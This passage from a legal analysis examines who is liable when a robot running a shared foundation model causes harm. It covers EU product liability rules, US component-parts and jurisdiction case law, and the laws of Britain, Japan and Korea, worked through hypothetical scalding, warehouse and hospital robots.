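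The supplier has a much more promising argument if it blames the robot's design. The robot maker chose the cameras, the hand, the controller and the safety layer, and a model that works well with one camera position can fail with another. A supplier could argue that no model would have worked with the robot's unusual camera position. The victim would answer that a model sold for use on many robots should cope with ordinary differences between them. Advertising matters because Article 7(2)(a) makes a product's presentation relevant to whether it is defective. A supplier that promises, as Google DeepMind does, that its model can control robots of any shape or size will find it harder to blame the robot's design.

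Often the model and the robot's design will both have contributed to an accident. The directive doesn't say whether the defense works when the robot's design is only part of the cause. Under Article 13(1), a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce the liability of a firm whose product was defective. This suggests that the supplier of a defective model remains liable even if a better safety layer would have prevented the accident. By the same rule, the supplier and the robot maker remain liable if an attacker triggers a fault planted in the weights, provided that the weakness made the product defective.

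The last major defense, known as the development risk defense, is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect (Article 11(1)(e)). Under Recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the supplier knew. For a product that stays within the manufacturer's control, the test includes knowledge that becomes available during that time. A supplier that runs a remote service therefore has to keep up with new research.

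The defense should fail for the glass defect, because researchers have already documented robots' trouble with transparent objects. The supplier would have a better case if a fault appeared only with a rare combination of lighting, clutter and camera angle. It could argue that the fault was beyond discovery because nobody can test every image. The victim could reply that the fault was discoverable, because anyone with the weights could have run those images. The directive doesn't specify how much searching the standard assumes. If courts accept the victim's reading, the defense will cover almost no fault in a model.

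Liability will also vary by country because Article 18 lets member states keep or introduce exceptions to this defense, subject to conditions. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defense altogether, Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products, and Hungary limits it for medicines. A supplier could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same model checkpoint.

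### When open weights are exempt

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business. Recital 14 describes such software as having openly shared source code that users can freely access, use, modify and redistribute. Many "open" models don't meet this description because their suppliers publish the weights but not the training data, and some licenses restrict use. The directive doesn't specify whether weights alone count as source code.

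Even a fully open model is exempt only if it is supplied non-commercially. A university laboratory that posts a checkpoint on a public site should qualify, and in principle so should a non-profit organization. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the model, or if it takes personal data in return and uses the data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. NVIDIA requires users to provide contact details before they download the backbone of GR00T N1.7, so the exemption might depend partly on what it does with those details.

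A broader objection to exempting such companies is that they may give models away for commercial reasons. NVIDIA gives GR00T away but sells the chips on which it runs at full speed, and under recital 26 free supply can still have "an economic or business character". On that reading, a large firm that publishes weights to sell hardware or cloud services is acting commercially and remains liable. The firm would reply that recital 14 protects software on open repositories, and that most companies have some business reason for what they publish. The first view seems closer to the text, since recital 14 does not protect software published as part of a commercial activity. No court has yet ruled on the question.

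If the exemption applies, the robot maker bears the liability alone. Under Recital 15, a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, while the person who wrote the software is not. A robot maker that chooses a university's checkpoint over a licensed one may save on fees, but it loses a second company that could share the cost of an accident.

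### Evidence in a foreign supplier's hands

The victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Someone scalded by a humanoid robot can easily prove the damage, but the defect and the causal link are hard to prove. The European Union's directive helps victims through disclosure and presumptions.

Under Article 9, a victim who has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see a document. A defendant may have to compile new documents and present them in a form that a non-specialist can understand. A robot maker could have to disclose the robot's logs, the data used for adaptation, test results and correspondence with the supplier.

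The directive limits disclosure to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a robot maker doesn't have to hand over training records it never had. The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a victim who sues only the robot maker may never see the model supplier's files.

The victim can solve part of this problem by also suing the supplier. If the supplier then ignores the order, Article 10(2)(a) requires the court to presume that the product was defective. This sanction is useful against a foreign company because the victim's own court can apply it without help from authorities abroad. The victim still has to bring the supplier into the case and later enforce the judgment. The text also leaves unclear whether the supplier's failure to comply counts against the robot maker.

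Three other presumptions don't depend on a refusal to disclose:

- The court presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm. A robot that lacks a legally required log falls into this group.
- It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. The European Law Institute points out that this works only where it is clear what the product should never do.
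- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of the defect.

Article 10(4) is likely to matter most for foundation models. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the victim shows they are likely but, even after disclosure, still finds them excessively difficult to prove, particularly because the case is technically complex. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of such complexity and does not require the victim to explain how an AI system works.

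The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions, but that is harder for a robot maker whose foreign supplier keeps the model's workings secret. A victim who can't inspect the model needs to show only that a defect is likely. The robot maker then has to show that there was none, often without being able to inspect the model either. The rules therefore shift much of the burden of missing evidence from the injured person to the firm that chose the model. Reed Smith advises companies to use their supply contracts to secure access to the information they may need to defend a claim.

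BDI (2026), the federation of German industry, argues that the new rules upset a balanced system at industry's expense and invite abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly and protect trade secrets more strongly. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, pointed to the burden on manufacturers, especially component makers, in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The objection has some force for small robot makers, but the alternative would leave the loss with the injured person, who knows least about the robot.

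National laws are already diverging on evidence, although Article 3 forbids stricter or milder rules except where the directive allows them. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, report that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their proposals, so ordinary difficulties might trigger the presumption. The lawyers doubt that the directive permits this and expect victims to sue in the countries with the most favorable rules. CMS's *Transposition Time* adds that the Swedish proposal contains no new disclosure rules because its drafters considered existing law sufficient.

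### What national fault law still has to cover

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have harmonized the rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over harm involving AI, in which the victim has to show that someone was careless. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The European Law Institute notes that there is now no common European scheme for such claims and that the details differ from country to country.

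The gap matters most for deployers. A hospital that uses another company's robot is not its manufacturer, so the Product Liability Directive doesn't make it liable. The institute cites a 2011 ruling in which the Court of Justice reached this conclusion about a hospital that had used a defective heated mattress during surgery. A patient who thinks the hospital ignored warnings or failed to train its staff has to rely on national law, without the directive's presumptions. So does a company that loses money because its robots stop working.

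National law also decides some questions within the directive, above all what counts as a cause. The institute gives the example of a device with proven defects in both its software and its hardware, where nobody can tell which defect caused the harm. Countries treat such cases differently. A victim can avoid much of the difficulty by suing the robot maker, which is liable for both defects, but a case against the model supplier may depend entirely on the national rule for causation.

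### The scald at home

Suppose the humanoid that scalds an older person with tea reached the market in 2027, in a member state that has transposed the directive. The directive covers the injury and the damage to the carpet, but not any damage to the robot itself. If the victim's health insurer paid for the treatment, it can take over that part of the claim where national law or a contract provides for it.

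The victim's claim against the robot maker looks strong. Serving tea is a foreseeable use of a household robot, and its users may not be able to move away from a spill in time. A court could well regard the spill as an obvious malfunction. If the court were unsure, the victim could invoke Article 10(4) and cite the robot's camera images, which show a full glass, a steady table and a hand in the wrong place. Disclosure would probably reveal that the firm had used plastic cups when it recorded its training data and ran its tests. The victim doesn't have to prove that using plastic cups was careless, but it makes a defect more likely.

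The claim against the supplier is less certain. The supplier would argue that training with plastic cups was the robot maker's design choice. The victim would need evidence that the original checkpoint already misjudged glass. If the weights are open, an independent expert could download the checkpoint and test it. Otherwise, the expert would depend on disclosure by the supplier, and a refusal to disclose would trigger the presumption of a defect. If the original model did have the fault, the supplier's best remaining argument is that a competent robot maker would have found and corrected it. That might help in a dispute between the two companies, but it shouldn't defeat the victim's claim.

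### The same fault in all three robots

The shared defect would lead to very different legal results for the three firms' customers.

| Robot | What happened | Position under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Home-help humanoid | Hot tea scalds a person | Claim against the first firm and the supplier |
| Warehouse robot | The gripper closes on nothing and loses a few seconds | No claim, because the company lost only time; an injured worker could claim |
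| Hospital robot | A vial goes missing and a patient misses a dose | Claim against the third firm and the supplier; claims against the hospital depend on national law |

The patient's main problem would be proving that the missed dose caused the later illness, and national law decides how close that connection must be. A nurse might have counted the vials and noticed the loss, but under Article 13(1) the nurse's omission doesn't reduce the firm's liability if the robot was defective.

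Winning one case would help the others only a little. Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, but it is aimed at products such as life-sustaining medical devices, for which people expect especially high safety. If a court extended the idea to household robots, two humanoids of the same make and software version might count as one series. A humanoid and a hospital cart probably would not, even though both started from the same checkpoint. A lawyer could argue that all copies of the checkpoint form one series because they started out identical, but each firm changed its copy during adaptation.

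Evidence disclosed in one case may not be available in another either. If the supplier discloses its test results to the scalded person under an order protecting trade secrets, the patient's lawyers may never see them. Member states have to publish final judgments only from appeal courts and the highest courts, so a case that settles early leaves no public record. The patient does have time, because the three-year limit for going to court starts only when the victim knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible, but the ten-year limit applies regardless.

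The supplier could face claims from everyone harmed by any robot built on its model, with no cap on the total, while each robot maker is liable only for its own machines. If the supplier can't pay the claims or doesn't respond to them, each robot maker still owes its own customers the full amount. If the robot maker also goes bankrupt, Article 8(5) allows member states to compensate the victims from a national fund, but doesn't require them to set one up.

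## Who is liable in the United States, Britain, Japan and Korea

Outside the European Union, someone scalded by a household robot can usually claim from the robot maker, but a claim against the model's supplier is much less certain. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product, and legislators in Britain, Japan and Korea wrote their strict-liability statutes for physical goods. Negligence claims, in which the victim must prove carelessness, therefore matter more in all four countries.

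### The component-parts doctrine

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many state courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law adopted in 1997 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 5, a commercial supplier of components is liable for harm caused by a defect in its component. Even if the component is sound, the supplier is liable for harm caused by a defect in the finished product if it "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design and that integration causes the defect.

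The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corp* (2001). A Sharp plant in Memphis used Komatsu presses on a line that another firm, Orii, had laid out to Sharp's specifications. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when anything breaks it. At the last press, the robot that unloaded finished parts stood inside the beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. A worker, McArthur Davis, reached in to remove a scrap of metal just as a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand. His own expert criticized the line rather than the press.

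The trial court had ruled for Komatsu because its presses were not unreasonably dangerous when they left the factory. The Tennessee court confirmed the legal rule and left Komatsu's case to the federal appeals court that had asked for its opinion. The rule exists so that component makers do not need experts to check their customers' designs.

If the model is sound but a robot maker mounts its camera where the table is out of view, the maker is in much the same position as the firms that laid out the press line, and the model's supplier is in Komatsu's position. If the checkpoint misjudges glass, the supplier may be liable for a defective component. A defect can be hard to show in a general-purpose model because a checkpoint may do nothing useful on a given robot until someone adapts it, whereas a switch can be tested against its specification. The fairest test would probably use the robots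 on which the supplier demonstrates its model. If the model misjudges glass there too, the supplier can't easily blame another firm's camera.

### When the supplier helps with adaptation

Under the Restatement's commentary, a supplier substantially participates if, for example, it designs a component specifically for the finished product, helps to change the product to accept the component, or plays a large part in choosing which component to use. Technical services or advice about the component are not enough by themselves.

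The supplier should therefore be safe if it publishes a retraining guide or answers a robot maker's questions. The risk is much greater if its engineers retrain the model on the robot maker's data, move the cameras and decide how fast the arm may go. The cases in between are hard to predict. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), a federal court in Florida found that a firm had not substantially participated merely by designing car seats with the carmaker, because most components have to fit a particular product.

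The leading AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), is about a chatbot. A mother sued in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, following months of conversations with characters on the Character A.I. app. She also sued Google, where the app's founders had previously worked on language models, alleging that it had contributed technology to the app's model and supplied the specialized computing the model needed. The judge applied section 5 and let the claim against Google as a component manufacturer go ahead. At that stage a court takes the claimant's allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Google did.

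The judge also limited the claim. Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. A supplier of open weights might rely on that passage, but a robot maker that downloads a checkpoint puts the supplier's own file into its product, which is different from using a published method. The supplier might do better to argue that giving weights away is not commercial distribution, an issue also disputed in Europe over open-source software.

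A separate aiding-and-abetting claim against Google also survived. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The mother alleged that internal Google reports had revealed the model's dangers. A robot model's supplier could face the same claim if it helped a customer launch a tea-serving robot after its own tests showed that the model mishandled glass.

The doctrine discourages suppliers from helping their customers, even though that help probably makes the robots safer. A supplier that sends engineers to correct a customer's camera position takes on a liability risk that it could avoid by publishing the model weights and offering no support. The usual defense of the rule is that a firm that helps make design decisions should answer for them.

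### Whether a model is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, which the Restatement defines as tangible personal property and other things that firms distribute and people use in a similar way. Courts have generally refused to count ideas and words as products. The judge in *Garcia* treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas or expression. The judge drew on a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver, and the trial court found that the app was a product.

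The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the decision. Later rulings have not resolved the question. In an article presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc, a law scholar at Maastricht University, points out that the same online gambling app counted as a product in one state but not in another. She also argues that the usual tests for defects fit AI badly because they were made for static objects, while AI products exhibit "behavior".

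Robot models should be easier to classify as products than chatbots. A VLA outputs numbers that move an arm, so a court has no opinion or story to protect. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a guide to wild mushrooms was not a product. It distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A VLA is much more like a chart than a mushroom guide. The argument is weaker for a planner on a remote server, which a supplier could call a service.

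This mainly affects the claim against the model's supplier. The robot is a tangible product whether or not its software counts as one, so its maker can't escape strict liability by arguing that the defect was in the model's weights.

### What a better design would have been

American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings, according to CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. A robot with a corrupted copy of the weights has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from what the maker intended. If every copy misjudges glass, the claimant will normally have to argue that the design is defective.

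For a design defect, the Restatement requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. With a trained model, the alternative could be different training data, another camera, a newer checkpoint or a limit on what the robot may do. The stereo cameras that Han and colleagues tested helped only slightly with glass cups, which would not persuade many juries. A robot that carries hot drinks only in lidded plastic mugs is a much better alternative, because it costs little, is easy to explain and doesn't require the claimant to have access to the model.

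That helps against the robot maker but not against the supplier, which doesn't choose the mugs. Against the supplier, the claimant would probably have to show that more training examples with glass would have prevented the accident. An expert could test this by retraining the model if its weights are open, but otherwise the claimant would need the supplier's files or cooperation. The supplier could reply that retraining might have made the robot worse at something else. Under the Restatement's commentary, an alternative isn't good enough if it introduces other dangers as great as the one it removes, so the claimant's expert should also check for negative flips.

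States differ on how much of this the claimant has to prove. Minnesota doesn't require claimants to prove that a feasible alternative design existed (Steenson, 1998, *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*). Florida's highest court rejected that requirement in 2015 and judges designs by what consumers expect. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This greatly helps claimants who can't inspect the model.

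### Who has to be warned

A supplier that knows its model handles glass badly could put a warning in the model card, where the robot maker would see it but the robot's users would not. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about raw asbestos, California's Supreme Court held that a supplier may leave its customer to warn users, provided that it actually and reasonably relies on the customer to do so. The court considered how serious the danger is, how likely the customer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could reach users directly.

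By that standard, a clear warning to an experienced robot maker would often be enough. A vague sentence about "challenging materials" would not be enough, nor would a good warning if the supplier knew that its customers routinely left it out of their manuals. A supplier of open weights can argue that it cannot reach the households where its model ends up. The warning must also be one that would have made a difference. For example, the robot maker's records might show that it would have added glass cups to its training data if it had been warned.

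It is harder to say when a supplier must warn about dangers that arise only in the finished product. Under section 5, it usually has no duty to warn if its component is sound and it took no part in the integration. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes a case in which people died after using a generator and their families sued Fuji, which had made only the engine. The trial court applied the Texas version of the component-parts doctrine and found that Fuji had no duty to warn.

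The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). The defendants had sold the Navy pumps, turbines and other equipment without the asbestos parts it needed to work, and the Navy added those parts. Two sailors later developed cancer. The court held, by six votes to three, that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires another part, it knows or should know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realize this. The majority rejected a broader duty to warn of every foreseeable combination because it would have forced manufacturers to guess what others might add. The dissenters thought the maker of the dangerous part should give the warning.

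A robot model easily meets the first condition, since it is useless without a body and cameras. If the supplier knows that its model often fails to detect glass through ordinary cameras, it probably meets the second. The third depends on the user. A robot maker may understand the problem from the model card, but an older person who buys a robot to make tea probably won't.

*DeVries* binds courts only in maritime cases, and state courts are divided. New York's highest court adopted a similar duty to warn in 2016 for products that need one another to work. California's Supreme Court had refused in 2012 to hold manufacturers liable for other companies' parts unless their own product contributed substantially to the harm or they participated substantially in creating the harmful combination. A supplier could therefore have a duty to warn in New York but not in California.

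Some states also require firms to warn about dangers they discover after the sale. Under the Restatement, this duty depends partly on whether the firm can identify and reach the people at risk. NVIDIA, which collects downloaders' contact details, would find it harder than a publisher that allows anonymous downloads to claim that it didn't know whom to warn.

### The AI LEAD Act and state law

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would settle many of these disputes. The bill would make every AI system a product under federal law, including systems built into hardware. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects.

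The bill defines design to include the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a supplier could not argue that nobody designed its model to knock over glasses. Claimants would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The bill ties this requirement to claims for careless design, and it is unclear whether it also applies to strict-liability claims. Claimants would not have to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

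The definitions are less clear for robot makers. A developer is anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies an AI system, and this seems to include a firm that builds a model into a humanoid and retrains it. But a change counts as a substantial modification only if the original developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Suppliers of robot foundation models expect customers to retrain the models, so normal adaptation probably wouldn't qualify.

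The bill treats anyone who uses an AI system as a deployer, even for private purposes. Deployers would normally be liable only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. Under a literal reading, a family whose humanoid scalds a guest could be liable for a foreign supplier's defect. The sponsors were probably thinking of companies, and a court might look for a narrower reading.

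Congress has not passed the bill. PolicyRisk's legislative database entry, *AI LEAD Act*, still lists it as "Introduced", and the bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Other proposals have not got much further. Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* a draft by Senate negotiators that would give AI firms a duty of care and override state AI laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley then promised another bill, on attacks by AI agents, which put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier to sue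 AI developers.

State law therefore still governs nearly all liability questions. Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the accident and argue that others were at fault.

### The deployer's duty of care

As in Europe, someone who seeks compensation from a hospital or warehouse for harm caused by its robot usually has to show that the hospital or warehouse was careless. The deployer's natural defense is that it bought the robot from a reputable firm and could not have looked inside the model. This defense often works for hidden defects in ordinary machines, because nobody expects a hospital to take apart a scanner before using it.

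But courts have long refused to let people hand over their own duties to a machine. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), an army plane on autopilot collided with a light aircraft, and a federal court in Ohio held that the pilot still had to keep a lookout. In *Pompeii Estates v. Consolidated Edison* (1977), a New York utility relied on its computer when it cut off power to an empty house in winter, and the pipes froze and burst. The court found the utility negligent and refused to let it blame the computer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot's answers were accurate.

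The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) divided responsibility between the maker of an automated system and the person using it. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot was looking down for a dropped phone when the car hit a parked vehicle and killed a young woman standing nearby. A federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla, which it ordered to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The driver was still responsible for watching the road despite being unable to inspect Autopilot's software, just as a nurse cannot inspect a VLA.

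These cases suggest that a user who can't inspect a machine has to take the precautions that remain possible, though none of them makes it careless to use such a machine. A hospital that can't examine the model can still try the robot with its own glass vials, count what arrives and stop using it after the first losses. If the hospital does none of this, its inability to inspect the model counts against it, because it knew it was relying on something it did not understand.

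Showing that every other hospital does the same won't help a hospital much. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tug owners then supplied working radios, but the court still found the owners negligent, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. What counts as an obvious precaution for robots will change as testing improves, so practices that were careful in 2026 may not be careful enough by 2030.

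In the United States, workers injured on the job usually can't sue their employer for negligence. They receive workers' compensation instead, which pays fixed benefits regardless of fault. A warehouse worker injured by a robot would therefore sue the robot maker or the supplier.

### Britain

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective "goods". SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* summarizes a legal statement in which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, concludes that this liability typically applies only when AI is embedded in a tangible product. The maker of a humanoid is therefore liable for a defect in the robot's model. A supplier that only offers weights for download probably isn't, because a component must itself be a product. The victim would have to sue that supplier for negligence.

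The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describes the act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, is consulting from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The provisional proposals in its *Product liability* would extend the act to software and AI, including downloads, and add online marketplaces and British representatives of foreign firms to those who may be liable. They would also let courts presume a defect in cases of exceptional difficulty with evidence. The commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, so a robot sold next year will almost certainly come under the old rules.

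The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of Parliament, finds that large AI developers are far too free to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, and that these businesses often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports the commission's warning that long supply chains can make it hard to tell who should be responsible for an AI system's output.

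Employees already have better protection. Under the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, if defective equipment injures a worker and the defect is someone else's fault, the law treats the employer as negligent, even if nobody can identify who was at fault. A nurse hurt by a delivery robot could therefore claim from the hospital without identifying the firm that caused the defect, though someone must still have been careless. A patient hurt by the same robot could not use the Act. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains that a hospital isn't vicariously liable for the robot, because AI is not a legal person, but can be liable for an employee who uses it negligently.

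### Japan and Korea

Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 covers manufactured or processed "movable property". It does not cover software alone, but a robot with faulty software can be a defective product. The maker is liable, as is a firm that imports the robot or sells it under its own name. A supplier of downloaded weights would generally face only a negligence claim under the Civil Code. The act concerns the product as the maker delivered it, so if a new checkpoint introduces a fault two years later, the maker can argue that the robot had no defect on delivery. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 did not change these rules.

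Korea's Product Liability Act also covers manufactured movable property, so a supplier of weights alone is probably outside it too. But the Act helps victims more against the robot maker. Since 2018, it has required courts to presume a defect and its causal link to the harm if the victim proves that the product was in normal use, that the harm came from something within the manufacturer's practical control, and that such harm doesn't ordinarily happen without a defect. A robot maker might object that its supplier controls the remote planner, but a court could answer that the maker chose the planner and built the robot around it.

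If a Korean manufacturer knows of a defect and does nothing, and someone is seriously injured or killed as a result, the court can award up to three times the actual loss. Every robot maker using a shared model risks this higher award if it leaves the old checkpoint in service after the supplier tells it about the glass fault, but not if it never hears of the fault. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates AI businesses but leaves compensation for defective products to the older law.

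### The three robots outside the European Union

The table shows how a strict-liability claim for the scald at home would probably fare, assuming the supplier's checkpoint caused the scald and the robot maker downloaded the weights.

| Country | Claim against the robot maker | Claim against the model's supplier |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Good, but many states require proof of a safer design | Possible where the court treats the weights as a product |
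| Britain | Good | Unlikely under the 1987 act |
| Japan | Good | Unlikely |
| Korea | Good, and the presumption helps with proof | Unlikely |

An American victim may also recover less than a European one. In some states each defendant pays only the share of damages that matches its fault, as Tesla did for the compensatory damages in *Benavides*. If a jury assigns half the fault to a foreign supplier that never appears in court, the victim could lose half the damages, unless the state holds the robot maker fully liable for its components. European law avoids this by making each firm liable to the victim for the whole amount.

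The warehouse still has no product-liability claim for the seconds its robot loses. The AI LEAD Act would recognize financial injury as harm, but only individuals and public prosecutors could sue under it, so the company would apparently have no claim. A British worker injured by the robot can sue the employer as well as the robot's suppliers, while an American worker normally can't sue the employer.

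In all four countries, the patient would probably sue the hospital first over the missed dose, because the hospital's failure to count the vials is easier to prove than a defect in a model. Unlike a European court, an American jury in a state that divides damages by fault could assign much of the blame to the hospital, and the robot maker would pay correspondingly less.

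## Recovering losses from a supplier abroad

A court can find a foreign model supplier liable without the injured person receiving money. The claimant first needs a court with jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the supplier. The claimant must then deliver the court papers abroad, obtain evidence from the supplier's country, win a judgment and find assets that a court can seize. The supplier can resist at every stage, and if it succeeds, the loss stays with the robot maker, an insurer or the injured person.

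### Whether an American court can hear the case

Under the U.S. Constitution, a state court can hear any kind of claim against a company that is incorporated or has its headquarters in that state. Any other company can normally be sued there only if it deliberately did business in the state and the claim arises from or relates to that business. Someone injured by a robot that runs NVIDIA's model can therefore sue NVIDIA at least in California, where it has its headquarters. A supplier from China, Korea or Europe has no home state in the U.S., and owning an American subsidiary doesn't by itself allow a state's courts to hear every kind of claim against it.

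The Supreme Court considered a claim against a foreign component maker in 1987. FindLaw's *Asahi Metal Industry Co. v. Superior Court* describes a motorcycle crash in California that badly injured the rider, Gary Zurcher, and killed his wife. Zurcher blamed the rear tire and sued Cheng Shin, the Taiwanese maker of its tube. Cheng Shin sought reimbursement from Asahi, the Japanese maker of the tube's valve. Zurcher then settled, so only Cheng Shin's claim against Asahi remained.

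Asahi had sold Cheng Shin at least 100,000 valves a year, but had no office, staff, property or advertising in California. All nine justices agreed that California's courts could not hear the claim. Eight of them thought it unfair to make a Japanese firm defend itself there against a Taiwanese one over sales in Taiwan. The justices split on whether a component maker's knowledge of where its parts will end up is enough for jurisdiction. Four thought it is not, and four thought it can be if the finished products regularly reach the state.

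The disagreement continued in the U.S. Supreme Court's *J. McIntyre Machinery, Ltd. v. Nicastro* (2011). A metal-shearing machine had cut off four of Robert Nicastro's fingers in New Jersey. Its English maker sold through an independent American distributor and attended trade shows in other states, and at most four of its machines reached New Jersey. The court held, by six votes to three, that New Jersey had no jurisdiction over the maker. Four of the six required the maker to have targeted New Jersey itself, not just the United States as a whole. The other two, including Justice Breyer, decided only that a single sale was too little. Breyer asked how a targeting rule would apply to a company that sells worldwide from its website, but left the question open. The dissenters objected that a foreign manufacturer could now avoid state courts by hiring a distributor.

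The court was more generous to victims in a 2021 case about two car accidents. According to SCOTUSblog's *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court*, the justices ruled eight to none that Ford's activities in Montana and Minnesota were enough for residents injured there to sue the company in their home states, although Ford had made and first sold the cars elsewhere. The claimants did not have to show that those activities had caused their claims, according to Willamette Law Online's *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court, et al* (2021).

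A supplier that deals only with the robot maker is still hard to sue. If a foreign supplier licenses its model's weights to a robot maker in Ohio, and one of the robots scalds someone in Arizona, the supplier has sold nothing to the victim and may have no customer in Arizona. The victim would need evidence that the supplier served the Arizona market in some other way, for example by advertising the model to firms there or training their technicians.

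A remote service gives the victim a better argument, because the supplier's servers exchange data with robots in Arizona every day. The terms of service may also help. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allow customers to use its models only in regions where Google makes them available. A foreign supplier with a similar clause could hardly deny that it had chosen to serve the United States, although it could still deny targeting Arizona. The argument is weakest for open weights, which a supplier posts once for the whole world, because that is close to the situation Breyer left open.

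The robot maker is often better placed than the victim to sue the supplier, because the two companies dealt with each other directly. An Ohio firm that sues for reimbursement in Ohio also has the local connection that Cheng Shin lacked in California. A Korean robot maker that compensated an American victim and then sued a Chinese supplier in an American court would be in much the same position as Cheng Shin.

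European courts apply national rules to defendants outside the Union. In Germany, for example, a court in the place where the injury happened can hear a claim over a wrongful act, so a person scalded in Munich should find this first stage easier than one scalded in Arizona.

### Court papers and evidence

The United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union belong to the Hague Service Convention. Under this treaty, a court can send its papers to an authority in the defendant's country, which delivers them. Translation and delivery can take months, and receiving the papers doesn't force the supplier to respond.

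The most useful evidence, such as training data and test results, may be on servers in the supplier's own country. A court can order a supplier that is a party to the case to produce it, but China and France, among others, restrict what companies may hand over to foreign courts. The supplier may risk a penalty in its own country if it obeys and a penalty abroad if it refuses. In a European product liability case, the court also presumes that the product was defective if the supplier refuses.

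### Ten years of litigation against Taishan Gypsum

Between 2004 and 2006, American builders short of materials used drywall (plasterboard) from China. It gave off a foul-smelling gas that blackened wiring and ruined appliances. Most of it came from Knauf, a German-based group with a Chinese subsidiary, and Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese company. Homeowners had similar complaints about both, so the difference in what they recovered shows how much recovery depends on a defendant's cooperation. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana recounts the history of both sets of claims in *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall* (2020).

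Knauf appeared in court in July 2009, lost a test case to one family, and agreed to a general settlement in December 2011. Homeowners could choose between money and a complete repair, and Knauf paid the lawyers separately. The court values the settlement at about $1.1 billion.

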